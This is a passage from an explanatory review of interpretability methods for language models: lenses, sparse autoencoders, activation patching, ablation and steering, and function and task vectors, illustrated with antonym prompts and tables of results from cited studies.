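On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts often included intermediate steps that the model did not write out. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle-layer readouts included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When a prompt asked in Chinese for the antonym of 小 (small), the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens useful for the same purpose but less reliable, particularly in earlier layers.

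A concept can appear in a J-lens readout even when the model isn't using it for the task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read Spanish passages and then did one of several tasks, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all of them. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A concept relevant to the task can also be missing from the readout. A model that had to predict an adjective did so without "adjective" appearing, and the word appeared only when the question asked for the part of speech. So finding "opposite" at the end of the antonym prompt would not prove that the model was using it, nor would its absence prove that the model had no representation of the task.

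Gurnee and colleagues state several other limits:

- The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. If a tokeniser splits "antonym" into "ant" and "onym", a readout of "ant" could mean the task or the insect.
- It gives a list of words without their relations, so "push", "pull" and "opposite" could appear together without any sign of which is the input.
- In roughly the first third of the layers the readouts are mostly noise, and nobody knows whether this is a fact about the model or a fault of the lens.
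- Some readouts in later layers make no sense either.
- They do not know how well the findings carry over to smaller models.

An amateur replication on two small GPT-2 models is relevant to the last of these. It measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model would output next, on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of the 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Fitting J on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference, though the original used 1,000 sequences.

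Next-token prediction is partly the wrong test for the J-lens. As *Silent Alarm* (2026) points out, a J-lens readout is not a prediction of the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues report that it predicts that token very poorly until the last few layers. But the replication also looked at tokens up to five places further ahead, where the J-lens ought to have an advantage, and it did worse than the logit lens there too. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the replication did not test unspoken intermediates such as "spider". The replication is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens is better on a small model, but it doesn't refute the results on Claude.

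There is little other independent evidence. In a seven-billion-parameter model, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found 25 prompts with a suppressed answer using the J-lens and 21 using the logit lens, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) chose a new target for J on models that reuse their layers, because the obvious target gave poor readouts. The adjusted lenses then passed intervention tests.

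### Splitting an activation into features

Lenses describe an activation in the model's vocabulary, and plenty of what a model tracks has no word. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own set of features from data. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, set out the procedure. The first step encodes the activation as a list z of feature strengths:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),

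where f removes negative values. The second reconstructs the activation from the list:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … )

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. The list is often 32 times as long as the activation or longer, but only a few entries are above zero at any moment. For the antonym prompt the result might be 3.1 of feature 804, 1.8 of feature 5,210, small amounts of a few others, and a remainder that the features do not capture (all invented).

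To find out what feature 804 represents, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most strongly. If they all ask for opposites, "asks for an opposite" is a reasonable label. But if they all contain the word "antonym", the feature may just detect that word. Hanna and colleagues say that how to evaluate such labels is an open question. One weakness of the method that Barez and colleagues list is that training again from a different random start can produce different features.

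A correct label doesn't show whether the feature affects the answer. Researchers try to trace such effects for one prompt with an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens, and an arrow's weight is the direct effect of one node on another. The features usually come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input. If researchers hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors fixed, the remaining calculation is linear, so they can compute the arrows' weights exactly. A graph for "The antonym of push is" might have arrows from "antonym" to an "opposites" feature, from "push" to a feature for physical force, and from both features to "pull". The researchers would then prune the weak arrows, group similar features, and change a few features in the model to test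 whether the effects match the graph.

The graph leaves two things unexplained. The first is the part of each feed-forward output that the transcoders fail to reproduce, which appears as "error nodes" with no interpretation. If much of the influence on "pull" comes from these nodes, the graph may be missing the mechanism. The second is why attention heads attend where they do. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph can include what a head carried from "antonym" to "is", but not why the head attended to "antonym". This is a serious omission for explaining how a prompt brings up a skill.

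An attribution graph also describes only one prompt. To draw a conclusion about antonyms in general, researchers would have to find the same features contributing to the answer for "hot", "early" and "accept".

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is a practical guide to the method. The researcher first runs the model on a "clean" prompt, on which it does the task, and saves the activations. A second, "corrupted" prompt differs in some way and leads to a different answer. The researcher reruns the model on the corrupted prompt, replacing one component's activity with the saved version, and checks whether the model now gives the answer it gave to the clean prompt.

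Here is an example for one attention head at the position of "is". **The numbers are invented.**

| Run | Prompt | Source of the head's output | Probability of "pull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The antonym of push is | the run itself | 0.80 |
| Corrupted | The past tense of push is | the run itself | 0.02 |
| Patched | The past tense of push is | The antonym of push is | 0.41 |
| Patched from another word | The past tense of push is | The antonym of hot is | 0.35 |

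The effect of the patch is the difference between the patched and the corrupted run:

0.41 − 0.02 = 0.39.

The gap between clean and corrupted is 0.78, so this one head restores half of it. The last row is a check on whether the head simply carried the finished answer. In that row, the source run led to "cold", yet the effect is still 0.33, so the head must have carried something closer to "find the opposite", which the rest of the model then applied to "push".

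The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching can find. If the corrupted prompt is "The antonym of hot is" and the clean prompt differs only in having "push" in place of "hot", patching would locate the components that track the word but miss those that represent the task, because the task is the same in both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre finds the components that track the landmark, while patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds those that track which fact the model looks up.

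Probabilities can also distort the size of an effect. Adding 2 to the logit of "pull" always multiplies its odds by about 7.4, but this raises its probability from 0.2% to only 1.5%, or from 50% to 88%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to measure the difference between two logits, here those of "pull" and "pushed". This difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model will make "pushed" less likely and so appear to favour "pull". It helps to look at both answers separately.

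Patching can also be run in the other direction, by putting corrupted activity into the clean run to see what breaks. The two directions do not mirror each other. Suppose that component A signals "antonym", component B supplies the meaning of "push", and a later component needs both:

| How A and B combine | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No effect, if B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
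| Either is enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

In the top left cell, A looks idle only because its partner is inactive. Restoring A and B together can then have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, called a superadditive effect. The case in the bottom right cell also occurs in real models, where backup heads take over when another head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing the main head would have revealed only about 30% of its contribution.

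Patching may also put the model in a state that it never enters in normal use. In the patched run above, one head behaves as if the task were antonyms while all the others behave as if it were past tenses. An ordinary prompt is unlikely to produce that mixture, so researchers may learn little from the response about how the model normally works. Using prompts that differ as little as possible reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

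### Ablation and steering

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and see which abilities suffer. The simplest way is to set its output to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a model, so setting a head to zero doesn't turn it "off" if it always outputs something near 5. Replacing the output with its average over many texts is somewhat better. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the argument that both methods push the model too far from activations it could actually have, and that using activations from a real run is safer.

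If removing six heads makes the model fail on antonyms, the heads may carry the antonym skill, or the model may need them for nearly everything. Barez and colleagues propose measuring specificity by dividing the effect on the target task by the total effect on all the tasks tested. In a made-up example, if removing the heads lowers the score by 40 points on antonyms, 5 on past tenses and 5 on capitals, specificity is 40/50, or 0.8. The figure depends heavily on the comparison tasks. Adding a synonym task whose score falls by 30 points would lower specificity to 0.5.

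Gurnee and colleagues found that ablation can damage some skills much more than others. At every position, across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions, leaving in place those for words the model was about to say. Even the heaviest version barely affected performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but performance on analogies, translation and decoding Caesar ciphers fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Decoding the ciphers therefore depends on something in the removed directions, but the experiment doesn't isolate a decoding component because those directions change from position to position.

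Steering works the other way round, by adding a direction v to the activation:

h ← h + α v,

where α sets the strength. If adding an "opposite" direction to "The past tense of push is" made the model say "pull", the direction would be enough to bring up the task in that context. It would not follow that the model normally uses it. Function vectors, built from the outputs of selected attention heads, apply steering to whole tasks.

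A related intervention swaps two directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the Chinese antonym example, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", and the model's answer changed from 大 to 长, the Chinese word for "long". This is strong evidence that the English-aligned activity affected the Chinese answer, but it concerns the answer's content rather than the task. To test the task, researchers could exchange "antonym" for "synonym" and check whether the model gave a word for "small".

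Such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Interventions can also make a response worse. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, this happened in 3 of 25 cases when a direction associated with false answers was removed.

### Controls

Most of these faults have a control that can expose them. Barez and colleagues recommend several, which for antonyms would look like this:

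| Control | In the antonym experiment | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A related task | Repeat the intervention on synonyms and past tenses | The component serves many word tasks |
| Random components | Patch or remove the same number of randomly chosen heads | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |
| Held-out wordings | Test "push is the opposite of" and bare example pairs | The finding depends on the word "antonym" |
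| Several strengths | Steer with α = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 | The effect appears only at a strength that damages the model |

A related task is a useful comparison only if it is close to the task being studied. The past-tense and antonym tasks both take a word and return a word, so a head that matters for antonyms but not past tenses is better evidence of a specific skill than one that matters for antonyms but not long division. Random components used for comparison need to match the tested components in size as well as number, since a large random vector can disrupt a model when a small one would not. Researchers also need to test held-out wordings, because a patching result strictly applies only to the kind of prompts that produced it.

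Trying several strengths can also prevent a false negative. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for one country, month, animal or number with the direction for another across 16 questions, 76 of 192 attempts produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101.

When a model might reach the same answer by two routes, researchers can hold one fixed to test the other. Gurnee and colleagues split their representation of each unstated intermediate result into a part that J-lens directions could express and a larger remainder. Swapping only the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they also kept the relevant J-lens directions at their original values. Most of the remainder's influence had therefore passed through those directions in later layers.

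## Can a single vector replace the prompt?

A language model shown ten pairs such as "hot" and "cold", then a new word, will usually answer with the new word's opposite. Without the pairs, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer should be an opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues tested whether a vector taken from inside the model could replace the pairs (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023).

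"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" first tests a crude way to replace the prompt with a single vector. The paper runs GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on many antonym prompts and averages its residual stream at the last token after layer 12. When this average is added at the same layer while the model reads a new word with no examples, GPT-J gives the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. Because the residual stream also holds much information besides the task, the paper then looks for the attention heads that add the task information.

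### Building a function vector

The search uses activation patching. A clean prompt contains ten correct pairs and a new input. A shuffled prompt has its answers in random order, so that "hot" might go with "night" and "day" with "cold". Shuffling keeps the format and the vocabulary but removes the relation between inputs and answers. The procedure for a task t is:

1. Run the model on 100 clean prompts and average each head's output at the last token. Call this average ā(t).
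2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its ā(t), and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head, with 25 shuffled prompts per task, and average the effects over all the tasks.
4. Keep the heads with the largest average effects.
5. Add up their values of ā(t).

In symbols, the function vector is

v(t) = sum of ā(t) over the chosen heads.

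Todd and colleagues then steered the model by adding this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The averaging in step 1 matters because each clean prompt ends in a different input. It mostly cancels the parts of a head's output that are specific to inputs like "push" or "early" and leaves the part that the antonym prompts share.

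Todd and colleagues kept ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Meta's Llama 2 70B. Even the strongest head in GPT-J raised the probability of the correct answer by only about five percentage points on average, so no single head conveys the task on its own. The chosen heads are mostly in the middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the example pairs.

Todd and colleagues chose one set of heads per model and used it for every task. The vectors for antonyms and for capitals therefore come from the same ten heads in GPT-J, and only the heads' outputs differ.

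### What the vector does

Todd and colleagues tried over 40 tasks and examined six closely: antonyms, capitalising a word, capitals of countries, English to French, past tenses and plurals. They counted only inputs that the model had answered correctly with ten good examples, so 100% would mean that the vector recovered everything the examples had provided. (Including the other inputs made little difference.) These are the averages over the six tasks:

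| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Adding GPT-J's average residual stream instead of the function vector reached only 9.5% with no examples, so selecting the heads made a large difference. On 34 further tasks with no examples, the function vectors scored 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. A few vectors had little effect in GPT-J, including those for synonyms and film review sentiment.

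The vectors also worked in prompts unlike those they came from. Across 20 other layouts with no examples, adding the vectors raised GPT-J's average score from 6.2% to 40.0%. In ordinary sentences, the antonym vector could override the wording. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced an antonym 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% with it. In one such sentence, GPT-J with the vector called "correct" a synonym for "erroneous".

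Function vectors work when added in the early and middle layers, but their effect drops to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. This drop suggests that the vector represents the task and that components in the middle layers execute it. If the vector simply made certain answers more likely, adding it late should work just as well, because the residual stream would carry it straight to the output.

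### More than a list of likely answers

The vector for capitals may just make the names of cities more likely. Results from the logit lens give this idea some support. The top words for the capitals vector are Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and those for the past-tense vector are verbs such as "received". The top words for the antonym vector are related to reversal, such as "negate", while those for the English-to-French vector are nonsense.

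To test the idea, Todd and colleagues constructed artificial vectors whose logit lens readout matched that of the real one, either for its top 100 words or for the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. They then added these to GPT-J in prompts with no examples:

| Task | Function vector | Top 100 words matched | Whole vocabulary matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
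| Capitals of countries | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For most tasks, the top 100 words reproduce little of the effect. Capitals are the exception, and a list of cities probably produces part of the effect there. The last column is harder to interpret because a vector in GPT-J has only a few thousand numbers. Matching 50,000 scores almost determines the vector's direction, and a near copy of the vector should work fairly well.

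The words the vector promotes are better evidence, because they depend on the input. When the input was Syria, the capitals vector raised the log-probability of "Damascus" by 4.9 and of "London" by 2.2, making them roughly 130 and 9 times as likely. The vector favoured Damascus for Syria and Pretoria for South Africa, which a fixed list of cities would not do.

Todd and colleagues also argue that the antonym vector can't be a simple step from one word's vector to another's. If adding a fixed vector v took "big" to "small", and adding it again took "small" back to "big", then

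big + v + v = big,

so v would have to be zero. This argument needs the function vector to work in both directions on the same pair, and an accuracy of 48% doesn't establish that. Sequences that wrap round give further evidence. With a "next item" vector, GPT-J answered "Monday" to Sunday, "Tuesday" to Monday, "January" to December and "a" to z, and a constant step could not lead all the way round such a cycle.

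### Adding tasks together

Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model could copy the first country, copy the last, or name the capital of either. Todd and colleagues tried to build a vector for the last country's capital from the vectors for three other tasks:

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first).

If each vector were the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation, "first" and "copy" would cancel and leave "last" and "capital". The table compares this sum with ten worked examples, and with a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task:

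| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: examples | GPT-J: direct vector | GPT-J: sum | Llama 2 70B: examples | Llama 2 70B: direct vector | Llama 2 70B: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

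In GPT-J, the sum for capitals did better than ten examples, while the sum for French hardly worked. In Llama 2 70B, the sum came within eight points of the direct vector on all eight tasks that Todd and colleagues tried. The addition therefore seems to lose little in that model, and French fails because even its direct vector is poor. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, however, the direct vector for capitals scored 73% and the sum only 37%.

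These sums combine a known way of choosing an item with a known operation, but they don't create a new operation. For example, they don't show whether adding a "next letter" vector twice would move a letter two places.

### Replacing the state instead of adding to it

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result at about the same time by a simpler method. Their prompts looked like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They proposed that the model compresses the examples S into a vector θ and then applies it to the input x:

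answer = f(x; θ(S)).

To keep θ independent of x, they ended the prompt with a dummy input such as "Plum" and saved the residual stream at the last arrow in an intermediate layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's state at the same layer with the saved one. Attention heads in later layers could still read "Corn" from its position, but the prompt no longer contained any examples.

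In Hendel and colleagues' tests on 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, models using a task vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without the vector they reached 10–20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed when its accuracy is close to that of worked examples and higher than that of the bare prompt. Hendel and colleagues' averages do well by this standard, but GPT-J's past-tense function vector, at about 20%, falls far short of what examples achieve.

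Replacing a state seems to work much better than adding an average state, which gave Todd and colleagues 9.5% in GPT-J. The tasks differed, but the gap is probably partly because addition leaves the position's old content in place, where it can interfere with the new task. The drawback of replacement is that it transfers everything at that position, including the format and any traces of the dummy input. A function vector is narrower because it contains only what a few heads contributed. The traces of the dummy input appear to be small, since Hendel and colleagues found that vectors for the same task clustered together whatever examples and dummy inputs they came from.

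They also tested what happens when the vector and the visible examples disagree. The model saw examples of one task while they inserted the vector for another:

| Task in the examples | Accuracy on it, no vector inserted | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 92% | Upper case | 77% |
| Last item of a list | 95% | First item of a list | 78% |
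| Past tense | 96% | "-ing" form | 95% |

So the model mostly followed the vector even though later layers could still attend to the examples.

### Where in the prompt the vector appears

Both methods take their vector from the token just before the answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, checked other positions in Google's Gemma 3 models. Their prompts put each input after "Q:" and each answer after "A:". The researchers copied the state at each formatting token (the Q, the A, the colons and the line break) onto the matching token of a prompt with no examples.

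The colon after "A" restored the task well, and most other tokens did not. Yet linear probes on tokens throughout the prompt could identify which of 14 tasks it contained.

The earlier tokens still matter. The heads that Todd and colleagues found attend to earlier answers, so the state at the last colon must draw on information from those positions. The copying test shows only that most single states from elsewhere in the prompt can't restore the task on their own.

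Li and colleagues found that vectors taken after more examples restored the task more accurately, roughly in step with the model's own improvement. They also report that a vector can guide an answer several words long, but its influence fades when the answer consists of independent subtasks. For tasks that require the model to track a changing state, the representation is spread over more tokens.

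### What each example contributes

If the vector improves with more examples, each example must add something to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured these contributions, mainly in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They blocked attention so that the last token could see only the input and one example, and extracted a function vector v(i) from that example alone. They then fitted the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

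v ≈ w(1) v(1) + w(2) v(2) + … + w(n) v(n).

The weights depended on an example's position but not on the particular prompt. The sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, where 1 means the same direction. Vectors for the same task tend to resemble one another, so this match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. But adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt with no examples also recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

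Function-vector heads don't attend equally to all the examples in a prompt. In a task that capitalises words, "dog → Dog" identifies the operation, while "Paris → Paris" would also fit plain copying. Wang and colleagues made prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, and found that the heads attended more to the clear ones. Part of this preference comes from the examples' own attention keys, the part of each token's representation that determines how strongly heads attend to it. When the researchers gave ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones, the preference disappeared. The preference was stronger when later examples could draw on earlier ones. In ordinary prompts without ambiguous examples, the heads mostly favoured recent examples.

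### Tasks that one vector does not carry

A single vector works poorly for some tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, vectors for counting the colours or the fruit in a list of three items recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with examples, even with 32 examples, although the models themselves improved as they were given more. Either the models do not condense the necessary steps into one token's state, or inserting that state does not restart those steps.

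*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) found a similar split between two tasks on the same kind of sentence. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not", and it affects the words "call customer service often". The vectors were tested on inputs that the models had answered correctly with ten examples. Vectors for finding the negation word reached about 90% on GPT-J and 80% on the newer Qwen3-4B. Vectors for finding the words it affects reached between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format.

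One possible reason is that the second task usually requires several words of output. This can't be the whole explanation, because one format asked only for the last affected word ("often"), and the vectors had little effect there in GPT-J either. But GPT-J scored only 24.5% in that format with examples, below a baseline of 56.9%, so its correct answers may have been partly luck, with little skill for a vector to trigger. Qwen3-4B is a better test, since it scored 76% when copying out the affected words. Yanaka and Yamamoto also found that task vectors, which replace the state, did better here than function vectors, perhaps because they overwrite results that earlier layers have computed.

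There is also a theoretical reason to expect failures. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like a single worked example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. They derive this for simplified transformers with linear attention, trained on problems in which each answer y is an unknown matrix W times the input x. The transformer estimates W from the examples. A single blended example, with input x\* and answer y\*, leads to a prediction proportional to

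y\* (x\* · x).

The bracket is just a number, so every prediction lies on the line through y\*, whatever the input.

Now suppose the task maps x to y and y back to x. Both predictions must lie on that line, so y is a multiple of x, and mapping y back to x is possible only if y = x or y = −x. A single vector should therefore fail on most two-way tasks, such as translating English words into French and French words into English in the same prompt. Dong and colleagues report that practical language models fail on such tasks, and that inserting several vectors into prompts that already contain examples improves accuracy.

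Antonyms seem to contradict this, since "hot" leads to "cold" and "cold" to "hot". This is probably because "give the opposite" is the same request in both directions, whereas the mixed translation prompt requires one of two operations depending on the input. Real models are also nonlinear. If the vector only has to trigger a computation that later layers can already perform, it doesn't need to contain each word's opposite.

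### Does a working vector represent the intended task?

A vector can produce the right answers and still represent something other than the task the researchers intended. Todd and colleagues' English-to-French vector came from single-word examples, but with it GPT-J sometimes continued a whole sentence in French. The vector may represent something closer to "switch to French" than "translate this word".

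Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, raise this as a general objection. They argue that finding task information in a model's hidden states does not show which parts of a concept the model has recovered or what irrelevant material it has included. Their experiments tested what models say about a rule and did not involve vectors. Four models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples of rules such as "attribute 1 is at least medium and attribute 5 is at most medium", where each input had seven or eight attributes. The models predicted new labels with 67–83% accuracy. But when asked for the rule, they listed nearly every attribute as relevant and never named exactly the right set. Applying their stated rules would have given 50–63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

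This is weaker evidence about vectors than it first appears, because stating a rule and using it are different abilities. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model only to state the rules, it went from stating none correctly to stating 96% correctly, but its predictions fell to chance. So a model that can't state a rule may still represent it in the activity that drives its predictions. The original models were also far from perfect at prediction, so they may not have had the full rule in any form.

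The objection is stronger as a criticism of the test inputs. If two concepts give the same answers on ordinary examples, accuracy on those examples can't distinguish them. For a vector made from rot-13 examples, testing on nonsense strings would help distinguish "move each letter 13 places" from "write a likely English sentence".

None of these results comes from a decoding task. Todd and colleagues' tasks include neither ciphers nor base64. The closest are their "next item" and "previous item" tasks, which include letters of the alphabet, and giving the previous letter amounts to decoding one letter of rot-1. Decoding a whole string also requires the model to keep track of its position, and the results on counting give some reason to doubt that one token's state could carry the entire process. The state might only need to specify the operation, with later computation carrying it out. But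 a vector that works by triggering an existing routine could not make a model decode rot-12 if the model had learned a routine only for rot-13.

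## Do instructions and examples switch on the same mechanism?

Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from worked examples, but a prompt can also give an instruction, such as "Decode this string." A competent model answers "Cairo" both to "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", which never mentions capitals, and to "Map a country to its capital city. Egypt:", which gives no examples. The model may form the same internal representation of the task from both prompts, or it may use two mechanisms that lead to the same answer. If it uses two, results about examples may not apply to instructions, and anyone monitoring a model for a particular task would have to look for each form separately.

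### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the method of Todd and colleagues to instructions. The original compared correct examples with shuffled ones, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced each instruction with uninformative text of about the same length that the model found about equally probable. They tried three kinds of replacement, shown here for the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term":

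| Replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| Tokens sampled from the model | "Success bearings line example" |
| Wikipedia text | "In normal gas exchange" |
| An instruction for another task | "Change to past state" |

A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task. For each model and task, the researchers kept the five instructions that worked best and averaged every attention head's output over 100 prompts that the model answered correctly. They scored each head, as Todd and colleagues had, by how much inserting its average output into the model raised the probability of the correct answer after an uninformative prompt. They then added up the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects.

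Davidson and colleagues tested 50 simple tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation, on 12 models with one to eight billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to predict text. The others, called tuned models here, were also trained to follow instructions.

Adding the vectors to prompts with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. With the written instructions, the tuned 3B and 8B Llama models scored 83% and 85%, so a vector can replace much of an instruction's effect but not all of it. The vectors did worse when the prompt contained shuffled examples, the setting where vectors from examples do best. They also did little for the base Llama 3.1 8B at the standard insertion point, a third of the way through the layers, but that point is a poor choice for this model.

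### How far the two sets of heads overlap

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared seven heads in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt mostly engage different heads. The overlap is still far above chance. The smaller model has 672 heads and the larger one 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average.

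Short and long instructions led to nearly the same heads, so noise in choosing the heads probably doesn't explain the low overlap. The choice of uninformative prompt is a more serious concern. A prompt with shuffled examples still shows the format and the kind of answer wanted, while a snippet of Wikipedia shows neither. The heads that repair one prompt may therefore differ from those that repair the other, even if the model represents the task the same way in both cases.

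Examples also have more concentrated effects. Across the 12 models, the top 20 heads for examples had on average two to five times the effect of the top 20 for instructions. If many heads each contribute a little to following an instruction, the top 20 capture less of the mechanism.

Davidson and colleagues also tested each set of heads on the other kind of prompt. These are the average effects per head in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points of probability:

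| Heads chosen with | Effect with examples | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The instruction heads help more with examples (0.37) than the example heads help with instructions (0.19). Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from examples is more basic to language models. But effects are larger with examples in general. As a share of the effect of the best heads for each kind of prompt, the instruction heads reach 25% with examples and the example heads reach 28% with instructions. In the other three models that the study examined most closely, the example heads have a clearly larger share, at 33–50% against 16–23%.

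Mixed vectors, which use one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to supply their activity, provide further evidence for the asymmetry. They mostly worked better when instructions chose the heads and examples supplied the activity than the other way round, though they did worse than ordinary vectors in every case. Vectors built from irrelevant heads left accuracy at or below the baseline, so an arbitrary set of heads would not have worked.

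Adding both function vectors at once generally gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, again except in the base Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests the two vectors contain different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. Doubling a vector matched the combination less often when the researchers tested it on the other kind of prompt or chose the best layer for it, so the stronger intervention may not explain the whole gain.

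### A task representation at the end of an instruction

Function vectors come from the last token of the prompt, where the model has already processed both the task and the input. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked at the residual stream at an earlier point, the punctuation mark that ends the instruction, and called it an instruction vector. This vector can't contain information about the input, which comes later in the prompt.

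The study used OLMo-2, a family of open models, with one and seven billion parameters. Each size came in three versions: a base model, a supervised version that had also learned from sample instructions and responses, and a preference-tuned version that had then learned which of two responses people prefer. The main tasks came in pairs that share their inputs:

| Input | One instruction | The other instruction |
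|---|---|---|
| An adjective | Give its comparative | Give its antonym |
| An animal | Name its typical colour | Say whether it can fly |

For "cold", the answers would be "colder" and "hot". Since the input is the same, only the instruction can explain the difference.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran the full prompt and saved each layer's state at the end of the instruction. They then ran the input with only a meaningless filler token before it, and replaced the filler's state in one or two layers with the saved state. They measured how much this changed the reciprocal rank of the correct answer. If the answer moves from tenth place among all possible tokens to second, its reciprocal rank rises from 1/10 to 1/2, an effect of 0.4.

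The best pairs of layers in the small models had average effects between 0.04 and 0.17. So the state at the end of the instruction carries some information about the task, but restoring it in two layers has a much smaller effect than restoring the whole instruction. By contrast, Li, Campbell and colleagues found that when the Gemma 3 models were given examples, most single states before the final colon did not restore the task. A model may form a representation of the task as soon as an instruction ends, but form one from examples only when it is about to answer. The models and procedures also differed, so the results are not directly comparable.

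### When two layers do more than their sum

For some tasks, restoring two layers together helped more than the two separate effects would suggest. If f is the effect of a patch, the patches in layers i and j are superadditive when

f(i and j together) > f(i) + f(j).

The clearest case is the question of whether an animal can fly. The study lists the ten strongest settings for each model, and the absence of a single layer from a list puts an upper limit on its effect:

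| Model | Layers | Effect together | Effect of each alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, base | 4 and 8 | 0.17 | at most 0.05 |
| 1B, supervised | 3 and 7 | 0.05 | at most 0.02 |
| 7B, base | 0 and 11 | 0.06 | at most 0.01 |

Something like this could happen if the model uses the instruction at several depths. One later computation might depend on the information in layer 4, and another on what layer 8 has added by processing the instruction again. Either state alone would then have little effect.

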